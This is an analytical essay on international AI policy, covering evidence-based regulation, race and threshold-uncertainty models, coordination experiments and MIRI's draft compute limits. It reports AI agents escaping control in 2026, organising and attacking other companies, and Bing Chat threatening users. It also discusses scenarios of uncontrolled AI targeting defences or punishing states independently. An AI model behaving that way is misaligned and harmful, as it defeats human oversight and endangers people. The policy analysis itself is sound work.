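If the evidence is too ambiguous to trigger limits, governments could start by improving it. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), an article in *Science* by 20 researchers, argues that policy should both draw on scientific evidence and help produce it. Disclosure by developers and testing by outsiders are the obvious ways to produce it. The article treats expert disagreement about a risk as a reason for governments to find faster ways of getting evidence. It presents this as common ground for governments with different aims, since the European Union's regulators and an American administration that wants dominance in AI both need to know which policies work.

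On this view, the mistake to avoid is a demanding rule aimed at the wrong risk. Anthropic's experience gives this worry some support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, the company's chief executive, Amodei, warns that when a developer sets a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, the ones that turn out to matter little may well take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. He says this has happened several times with Anthropic's own policies, which the company can change much more easily than a legislature can change a law.

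The main objection is that a high standard of evidence favours delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made it in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, five months before the *Science* article appeared. They were responding to a 2024 article by many of the researchers who later wrote the *Science* article. The 2024 article said that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

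Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased because companies control much of it. In 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because those documents may later help someone sue them. If governments demand proof of danger before they require disclosure, companies that find such proof have a reason not to record it.

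A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the same calculation that applies to a run of failed tests. A government that waited for evidence of harm would have had none until the tenth flight.

Casper and colleagues resolve much of the dispute by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule about nutrition labels is procedural. Ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to introduce process regulation at once, because process regulation will help governments learn more. If a government requires too many developers to register their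 models, the result is some unnecessary paperwork.

They list 15 measures of this kind, including registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one. Countries could include most of them in an international agreement without settling how dangerous AI is.

The 2025 article comes close to this position when it calls for governments to help generate evidence. The remaining dispute is over how long limits on AI itself should wait. Casper and colleagues don't settle that, since they allow that ignorance may justify waiting. Supporters of a ban would add that reporting a catastrophe doesn't help if it is the first clear evidence.

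### From disclosure to binding tests

Amodei's essay shows how someone can move from one of these responses to another without giving up the reasoning behind it. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic knew AI might one day escape control or help people make biological weapons, but not what form the risks would take or how to test for them. The company therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Evidence from these disclosures could later help legislators write more precise rules.

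By June 2026 Amodei thought that time had come, mainly because of what Mythos Preview had shown about hacking. His essay compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that qualified outsiders be required to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei accepts that stronger measures may be necessary soon if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but adds, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

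This looks like a success for the evidence-first approach, since disclosure came first and stricter rules followed the evidence. But the decisive evidence was about hacking, the threat that testers can measure best. Amodei writes only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious loss of control may come soon after. His case for binding tests on those risks therefore depends partly on expecting them to develop as hacking did. He also worries that current policy is at least a year behind the technology, the delay that Casper and colleagues warned about.

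### Preparing for several futures

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, co-wrote the *Science* article, but he and his colleague Sayash Kapoor are best known for a different argument. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* contends that AI will probably change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly even when inventions come quickly. If so, drastic measures against superintelligence would do a great deal of damage without any benefit. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands, for example, would reduce competition and leave society dependent on a few systems that might all fail in the same way.

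Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means reducing the damage when something goes wrong, whatever the cause. Governments can help defenders to patch software faster, protect essential services and monitor how people misuse AI. These measures are worth taking under many different forecasts. Karnofsky's example is that strict controls on synthetic DNA and other materials might stop someone from making a biological weapon even with expert advice from an AI.

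Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust probabilities of catastrophe. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they write, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions" (quoted by Casper and colleagues). One way to compare policies without probabilities is by regret, meaning how much worse a policy turns out than the best one for the future that arrives. A cautious planner picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The numbers in this invented example are losses.

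| Policy | AI stays an ordinary technology | AI escapes control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban that everyone obeys | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Resilience | 5 | 300 | 250 |
| Neither | 0 | 1,000 | 950 |

The planner should choose the ban, even though resilience does tolerably well in both futures, because resilience leaves a regret of 250 if AI escapes control. Resilience would be the better choice only if it cut the loss in that future from 300 to below 90. Distrust of probabilities is therefore not enough to justify resilience over a ban. A planner who accepts probabilities and minimises expected loss would choose resilience if the chance of losing control was below about 12%.

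The result reverses if a rival can ignore the ban. The loss under the ban if AI escapes control could then be 1,040, the full loss from the catastrophe plus the loss from the ban itself, which would make resilience a much better choice. Much of the case for resilience therefore depends on the claim that states can't keep a widely useful technology from spreading.

The most serious problem for resilience is that defence may be much weaker against some threats than others. Software companies can patch millions of computers in a day, but nobody can vaccinate a population that quickly. Amodei expects severe biological risks to be much harder to manage than hacking because biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. And if AI escaped human control, the systems set up to limit the damage might be among its first targets.

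### The costs of holding back

Some opponents of binding international limits think that AI is dangerous but that restraint would make the danger worse, because they fear that a country that holds back will lose its lead to one that doesn't. The American government made a version of this argument when it rejected global controls at the UN. In the essay where he asks for binding tests at home, Amodei also argues that a lead might matter a great deal, because a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition with compatible safety rules, share chips within it and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards.

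In a June 2026 report, Anthropic said that a slowdown would probably be good if it were possible, but that a wider agreement would be difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", and earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build. Goldstein (2026) discusses the report in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He thinks the company neglected the greatest obstacle, China, without whose participation a worldwide pause would be unachievable. Both Anthropic and Goldstein still favour trying to reach an agreement, so their doubts about verification carry more weight than the same doubts from someone who opposes any limits.

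Another fear is that a ban would concentrate power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, raised it after scientists and public figures signed an open letter in 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Ball thinks the proposal would lead to a global body that builds the technology itself. Governments already have armies and police, and a group of them would then have sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". The objection is weaker against a treaty that forbids everyone from building superintelligence, though such a treaty would still need inspectors with considerable power.

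The best reply to the argument about losing the lead is that the lead may be worthless. If nobody can control superintelligence, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else, which is why Miotti argues that no country has an interest in building it. Even a partial lead can be dangerous, because a rival that fears permanent defeat may attack while it still can. This reply will not persuade people who expect AI to remain controllable. They think the lead is worth having, and that an agreement a rival can secretly break is worse than none.

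### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed attempt to combine these positions. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040 while development continues slowly. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the proposal as a "verified slowdown".

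Larsen and colleagues accept MIRI's fear of losing control but don't propose to stop all progress. They want developers to disclose all AI research, which is much more than most advocates of gathering evidence first ask for. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Outsiders could then check the companies' work, and governments could enforce safeguards as the systems improved.

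The plan also addresses concerns about concentrated power. Larsen and colleagues think the current AI race would concentrate power even if it went well, because a tiny group would briefly control the world's only superintelligences. Open research would let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. To discourage cheating, the plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI computing power.

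Larsen and colleagues describe the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. They wrote it as a scenario because they think most policy proposals look less convincing once someone tries to describe, step by step, how the proposals would succeed. The method exposes some problems in their own plan. Publishing all research makes secret progress less valuable while the agreement holds, but if the agreement collapsed, many more companies and states would know how to build superintelligence. Threatening to destroy data centres may deter cheating but also creates a risk of war.

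The timing has also become harder to defend. In the scenario, the agreement comes "only in the nick of time" in 2029. Several members of the same group now expect AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right, the agreement would come about two years after AI had taken over much of the research it was meant to slow. But Larsen and colleagues said they wanted something like the plan soon, so the new forecast challenges the scenario's dates more than its aims.

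### The facts in dispute

The deepest disagreement is about how much time people will have to respond once there is convincing evidence of danger. If they have several years, governments can gather evidence first and set limits later, but if they have a few weeks, only a ban or an early slowdown could take effect in time. In a joint 2025 article, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI with fully human abilities would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They disagree about whether that will happen. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and of how quickly companies hand important work over to it, should gradually favor one side's forecast.

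People also disagree about what the incidents of 2026 show. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) emphasises that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May, organised themselves in groups and attacked other companies in July. Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, sees ordinary negligence, as if a company had sent a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would finish without crashing. If Newport is right, better engineering and penalties for carelessness should make such incidents rare. If they keep happening at careful companies, the case for stopping becomes stronger. Compulsory incident reports would help show which is happening. OpenAI gave no public account of the escapes until the end of July.

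The argument about resilience depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers, which may differ between hacking and biology. Governments can track how quickly organisations patch the flaws that AI finds, and how often attackers exploit them first. For biological weapons, governments will have to rely on exercises and on tests of how well DNA suppliers screen their orders, because the direct evidence would be an attack.

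Whether states can hide a large training run is easier to investigate. Miotti thinks chips and data centres are traceable for now, while Anthropic thinks training runs are much easier to conceal than missiles. Governments could test this by having one team try to hide runs from another, and repeat the exercise as algorithms improve. If the second team usually found the runs, that would weaken the objection that only honest countries would slow down. If it usually missed them, both a ban and *AI 2040* would be much less credible.

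It is also unclear how long a lead in AI lasts and what it is worth. A six-month lead that competitors regularly erase is a modest thing to give up for safety. But if automated research lets the leader pull further ahead each month, the same lead could allow one country to dominate the rest, and governments would be much less willing to give it up.

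## Whether uncertainty makes states more or less willing to agree

A government that can't tell how long its lead in AI will last also can't tell how much it would give up by accepting limits. Some political scientists think this uncertainty makes agreement easier. But states also don't know how capable AI must become before it is dangerous, and in experiments modelled on climate negotiations, uncertainty about where danger begins destroyed cooperation.

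### The veil of uncertainty

Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, uses the term "veil of uncertainty" for a situation in which people find it hard to predict how an institution will affect their interests over time. The idea comes from a 1985 book on constitutions by Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. Young's veil resembles John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society, except that a government behind Young's veil knows its place but not whether a given rule will help or hurt it in ten years.

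Suppose two countries are racing to develop AI, and a proposed limit would leave the eventual winner 10 units worse off and the loser 30 units better off. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects to gain 10 units from the limit, and both should sign. If a study reveals who will win before they sign, that country will refuse, although the limit would leave the two better off by 20 units in total. The other country could offer to pay it more than 10 units, but rivals seldom pay each other to slow down.

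According to the economist Charles Kolstad, Young later argued that uncertainty can be good for international environmental agreements. Formal models give the idea some support. In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Finus and Pintassilgo (2010) report that Na and Shin showed in 1998 how uncertainty can help agreements that countries keep only out of self-interest. They add that later papers also found that learning could do harm. Finus and Pintassilgo wanted to test how general the result was, since governments spend heavily on research to reduce the same uncertainty.

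Uncertainty helps states agree only if it hides who will win. In the example, a country that puts its own chance of winning above 75% will refuse to sign. Agreement also depends on whether the countries' beliefs are compatible. If each is 80% sure that it will win, each expects to lose 2 units by signing, so both refuse, even though they can't both be right.

States can predict who would benefit from some AI rules more easily than from others. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe China as slightly behind the United States and report that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it catching up. Both governments can see whom a freeze at today's level would favour, but they can't predict whose AI agent will escape next or whose networks it will enter. That uncertainty may be one reason they could agree to set up an incident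 channel.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Suppose ten states will each lose 50 units if AI development crosses some dangerous line. They can avoid this by holding back, and each unit of restraint costs the state that provides it 1. If everyone knows that 150 units of restraint in total will be enough, each state can provide 15. A state that provided only 14 would save 1 and lose 50, so no state has a reason to cheat. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, says that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement".

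The states still need a treaty, because there is another stable outcome in which none of them holds back. A single state would have to give up 150 to prevent its own loss of 50, so it will hold back only if it expects the others to do so too. Economists call this a coordination game, in which the players want the same outcome and mainly need to be sure the others will do their part.

Now suppose the amount of restraint needed may be anywhere from 100 to 200 units, with every value equally likely. The group does best to provide 200, or 20 per state, and avoid catastrophe for certain. But within that range, each extra unit of restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth 5 units to the group but only 0.5 to the state that provides it, which gives up 1 to do so. If nine states provide 20 each and the tenth provides nothing, the tenth saves 20 and faces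 a 20% chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 10. Every state can make the same calculation, so none provides any restraint. The coordination game has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect. If the catastrophe might cost each state anything from 20 to 80, the average loss is still 50, and paying 15 to avoid it is still worthwhile.

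In general, a further unit of restraint is worth the loss divided by the width of the range in which the line might lie. With a loss of 50, cooperation can survive a range up to 50 units wide, such as 125 to 175. With a loss of 200, it can survive the full range from 100 to 200. A government convinced that superintelligence would destroy it therefore needs only a rough idea of where the line is. But a government that sees a 5% chance of a loss of 1,000 will count it as a loss of 50, and will be back in the dilemma. Doubt about whether the danger exists therefore makes it harder to cooperate despite doubt about where it lies.

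### The experiments

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of the game. Nobody told them that the game was about the climate.

Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, ten of which cost €0.10 each and ten €1 each. They also received €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so that nobody would end up owing money. Every chip bought earned €0.05 for every group member. If the group bought too few, each member lost about €15. Before deciding how many chips to buy, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding. A spinning wheel determined any uncertain quantity at the end.

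| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average target proposed | Average chips bought per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (150 chips needed, €15 loss) | 8 of 10 | 152 | 151 |
| The loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 149 | 156 |
| The threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 0 of 10 | 166 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 80 |

The two groups that failed with a known threshold each contained one player who gave far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, most groups didn't reach even 100 chips, the minimum that could have prevented catastrophe. The four groups that did better still faced at least an 80% chance of catastrophe, and all four suffered it when the wheel was spun.

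Students who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, then bought about half as many chips. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% when nothing was uncertain. In a questionnaire, students said they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg see a similar pattern in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which governments endorsed limiting global warming to 2 °C and then pledged cuts far too small to meet that limit. Ambitious joint declarations about AI may therefore be poor evidence that binding limits will follow.

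The theory predicted that selfish players who didn't know the threshold would buy nothing, but more than a third of the students in that position bought exactly ten chips, the number available at the low price. States may likewise agree to measures that demand little of them, such as sharing research or reporting incidents, even when they don't know where the danger lies. In the experiment, however, ten chips from every player would only have brought the group to the bottom of the range.

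In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) asked how precisely a group needs to know the threshold to cooperate. They ran the same game with 500 students, using a fixed loss of €15 and five ranges for the threshold. The theory predicted that cooperation would fail once the range exceeded about 16 chips.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
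|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same games. The new evidence is therefore in the middle three rows, and it fits the theory well. When the range was 145 to 155, the six groups that weren't certain of safety still had at least a 30% chance of it, but every group failed when the range was only 10 chips wider.

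Those players knew the threshold to within 7% either way, and that wasn't enough. Knowledge of AI is far less precise, which is partly why the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares drafted leaves such a wide margin. The 7% figure shouldn't be applied to AI, since it depends on the size of the loss and the price of a chip in the game. But it may well be true of AI too that better measurement can barely improve cooperation until the range of uncertainty is narrow enough, and then can improve it a great deal.

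### Rivals who know each other's strength

Players in these games saved money by holding back less than the others, but they didn't win anything by getting ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI takes the prize. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

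A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. As μ increases, the race depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety each team would choose, given that its rivals were making the same calculation. If n teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Their formulas give these risks for two teams at maximum enmity:

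| Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Knowledge makes this race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak also knows it has little chance of winning unless it skimps on safety. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, two closely matched teams will both skimp on safety, because a small edge decides the race. A wide gap reduces the danger, since the laggard gives up and the leader can be careful. But as skill becomes more important, close races and races between two weak teams both become rarer, and close races do so more slowly. Public knowledge is therefore the most dangerous condition when enmity is high.

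When the teams are less hostile, public knowledge of capabilities can become less risky than private knowledge. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 42% if every team knows all the teams' capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own. Going from two teams to five also raises the risk under full knowledge, from 42% to 67% at maximum enmity and a μ of 2.

In this model the better score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

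e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and over 99% if m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because giving up a little safety greatly improves a state's chance of winning. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6, and safer when it is below. A larger role for luck quickly reduces what close rivals can gain by cutting corners, but it does less to reassure a state that knows it is weak and doesn't know how strong its rival is.

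Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States, believing itself far behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers think that credible information about Soviet missiles might have prevented the race. In the space race, by contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the two sides were close. The Americans then sped up and launched a satellite within four months.

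These cases are illustrations more than tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one for each combination of information and gap, and the missile case is mainly evidence that the United States built more missiles, not that it took less care with them. The models also leave out treaties. They describe how states behave without an agreement, and therefore how much states could gain from one. The benefit of agreeing and the temptation to cheat are both greatest in a close and decisive race.

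The models suggest a danger in agreeing to share information without agreeing on limits. Suppose the United States and China adopted common capability tests and published the results. If the results showed a wide gap, the country behind might stop trying to catch up by taking risks. If they showed a near tie, and both governments thought a small lead would be decisive, each might cut back on safety. Public benchmarks already rank released AI models fairly clearly, so the tests would add the most information about unreleased ones.

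Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. It would be very decisive if automated research let the leader keep pulling ahead, but not if competitors soon caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states know and agree on how decisive the race is, but they point out that a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive. They therefore warn against hype about rapid progress. In 2023 they gave the excitement about language models as an example, though it looks less like hype now.

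### From ten players to two powers

Two countries lead in AI, far fewer than take part in climate negotiations. This should make restraint easier, because each bears a larger share of the harm. Suppose the two face the same total loss as the ten states did, or 250 each, and the restraint needed is again anywhere from 100 to 200 units. A further unit is now worth 2.5 to the state that provides it, and that state still loses 1 by providing it. Each will therefore provide 100 if the other does, so the agreement can hold even though the threshold is uncertain.

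The advantage of leading can destroy the agreement again. Suppose that each unit of restraint a state withholds also gives it a lead worth 2, at an equal loss to its rival. Cheating by one unit now brings a gain of 3 and an expected loss of 2.5, so both states cheat, even though the lead adds nothing to their combined payoff. If both knew that exactly 150 units were needed, the agreement could survive, because a state that abandoned its whole share of 75 would gain 225 and lose 250.

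Countries' restraint on AI may also combine differently from players' contributions in the experiments, where one player's extra chips could make up for another's shortfall. The risk of losing control of AI may depend mostly on the single most dangerous project. If so, once one country has gone further than the rest, the others might add little risk by catching up, and one defector could remove everyone's reason to hold back. This would make AI harder to deal with than climate change, where each tonne of emissions a country avoids helps somewhat whatever the others do.

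Some differences favour agreement. The students made one binding choice and couldn't respond to cheating, whereas governments deal with each other for decades and can retaliate. Laggards may also be more cautious than people fear. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find in their model that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

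The United States and China may well be more than moderately hostile. Lim and Kok report that even in a September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger". They also quote George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, as saying that China regards America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. If each side would find the other's victory nearly as bad as a disaster, e is close to 1, the value at which the race models give the highest risks.

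### Waiting for a warning

If scientists can't locate the danger, a serious but survivable accident might persuade governments to act. In the threshold game, such a warning can help by raising the loss that states expect or by narrowing the range in which the threshold may lie. If AI agents shut down several countries' power grids for a week, governments would probably take the danger more seriously, but they might still not know how capable an AI must be before nobody can stop it.

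*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested warnings that narrow the range of possible thresholds. The 240 participants, from the University of Western Australia, played in groups of six, with ten groups in each version. Each player had $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money.

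Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. At the start of round six, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Had the threshold turned out to be $120 in every game, the groups that succeeded would have been

- 9 of 10 that knew the threshold from the start
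- 3 of 10 that received no warning
- 4 of 10 that received the wide range
- 7 of 10 that received the narrow range.

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But with so few groups, the difference between 3 and 7 successes could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning reached the $132 that would have guaranteed safety, even though this required just $22 from each player.

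Before the warning came, players had also been contributing about as much as those who knew the threshold. But a warning about AI would reach governments that had barely begun to hold back, so they would have more to make up in the time left.

States can also narrow the range by developing AI further without causing a catastrophe. Suppose the ten states in the threshold game keep developing AI until they can provide at most 150 units of restraint, and nothing goes wrong. They then know that the amount needed is between 100 and 150, a range just narrow enough for cooperation. But they had a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe on the way.

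Few disasters have led quickly to limits. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986 and fallout spread across Europe, governments adopted two conventions within five months. It helped that the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, that the Soviet Union was a member, and that the agency's staff had technical and legal expertise. But the conventions covered only notification of nuclear accidents and assistance after them, and put no limit on reactors. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose effects stayed within the United States, led to no treaty. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

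The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for an agreement on actual limits. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict the chemicals responsible. By then a UN agency had spent years preparing for an agreement, and the American manufacturer DuPont had developed substitutes it could sell. No one has a substitute for frontier AI that companies could profitably sell instead.

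The AI incidents of 2026 have so far followed the pattern of Chernobyl. Investigators traced the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's agents, and within months the two leading powers had agreed to warn each other about such incidents, but not to limit what they build. A worse incident might lead governments to agree to more, especially if they had a draft agreement ready, or to less if nobody could establish whose system was responsible. The long dispute over the origin of COVID-19 made cooperation between the United States and China harder, and the pandemic treaty that followed took more than three years to negotiate.

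### Making defection unprofitable

When the threshold is too uncertain for fear of crossing it to deter cheating, states can penalize cheating themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that didn't join. In the ten-state example with the wide range, a state that provides nothing while the others provide 20 each ends up 10 units better off. A trade penalty of more than 10 units removes that advantage without anyone having to learn where the threshold is. Barrett and Dannenberg also suggest technical standards that become more valuable as more countries adopt them, as happened with rules on oil pollution from tankers.

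Penalties are harder to apply in an AI agreement. A coalition could deny advanced chips to a small country that refused to join, but it couldn't easily do the same to the United States, and the two leading powers would mostly have to punish each other. Any penalty also depends on verification, since states can't punish cheating they don't detect.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that a future superintelligence could enforce agreements on AI. States and companies would publicly declare that anyone who gains by breaking such an agreement should lose more than they gained. If enough people endorsed the declaration, it would probably end up in the training data of later systems. A superintelligence that broadly shared human values might then refuse to reward those who built it by cheating, or might punish them. Anyone planning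 to cheat would have to take this possibility into account.

Suppose that a cheater gains 100 if the AI goes along with the cheating and loses 50 if the AI enforces the agreement. Cheating is then unprofitable only if the chance of enforcement is above two-thirds. If the punishment leaves the cheater 400 worse off, a chance above 20% is enough. A severe punishment could therefore deter cheating even if few people expected it, as long as those considering cheating thought there was a real chance of it.

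However, the governments most tempted to cheat are probably those most confident that they can build an AI that obeys only them. Manheim replies that a system with no regard for wider norms would be untrustworthy and disastrous for its makers too. That may be true, but governments have long relied on armies and intelligence services that put orders above foreign opinion. An AI that escapes control altogether has no particular reason to honour the declaration. The threat therefore works only if the AI is willing to respect the agreement and independent enough to defy its owners. An AI that decides for itself which states to punish would alarm many people who want a treaty.

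Manheim says the declaration "certainly isn't sufficient" for safety and would shift incentives "at least marginally". It would require very little, which counts in its favour. But there would have to be an agreement for it to protect, and Manheim leaves companies and countries to work out the actual rules.

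## How a treaty sets limits when capability cannot be measured directly

The limit itself is the hardest rule to write. Ideally, a treaty would forbid models with certain dangerous capabilities, but states have to apply a limit before training starts, when there is no model to test. Even after training, a model may have abilities that tests didn't reveal. Drafters therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for capability or risk.

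Arms-control treaties have long relied on proxies for military capability. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, although governments cared about what the ships could do in battle. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which hindered work on larger warheads. The choice of proxy depends partly on what each side can check. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect.

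Proposals for AI use three main kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How outsiders can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large training runs, before they start | Strong models that better methods produce with less compute | Counting chips and monitoring data centres |
| A tested capability | Models that show a named dangerous ability | Abilities that testers fail to bring out or don't think of | Testing the model itself |
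| A general measure, such as prediction error | Broad improvement, including abilities nobody tests for | Which abilities a model has and, for prediction error, gains made after pre-training | Running the model on text it hasn't seen |

### The MIRI draft's limits on compute

The most detailed compute limit comes from MIRI's technical governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and closely resembles the draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The proposal defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody can safely test for. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but they think nobody can confidently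 predict that in advance.

| What the draft limits | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | Banned above 10²⁴ operations | To stay below the level that looked dangerous with the methods of 2025 |
| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10²³ operations | To prevent large changes to models that people already have |
| Training without approval | Allowed up to 10²² operations | To leave hobbyists and small projects alone |
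| Chips outside monitored sites | At most 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, in one cluster | To make secret training slow |

The main cap was already below the frontier when Scher and colleagues chose it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴. Many of those models have public weights, so a treaty can't stop people from using them. The separate cap on further training is meant to keep people from making these models much more capable.

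For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer must submit its code and data for review and use only approved techniques. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both give written permission on site. This is stricter than the book's version, which lets a run go ahead if the agency doesn't respond in time. The agency can make exceptions, even above the main cap, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

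The chip limit makes the caps on training harder to evade. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore do a small run without permission, but a run large enough to be banned outright would take a long time.

States would have 120 days to list their larger clusters and bring them into declared sites. Inspectors there could measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would let people keep using existing models while making it hard to train new ones. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

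Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their limit of 16 chips is in the range where they expect enforcement to be hard.

As drafted, inspections of suspected secret sites require the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its intelligence services, and the agency must share everything it learns with both. These sources may be enough to expose a huge data centre, but they are much less useful for finding a small one.

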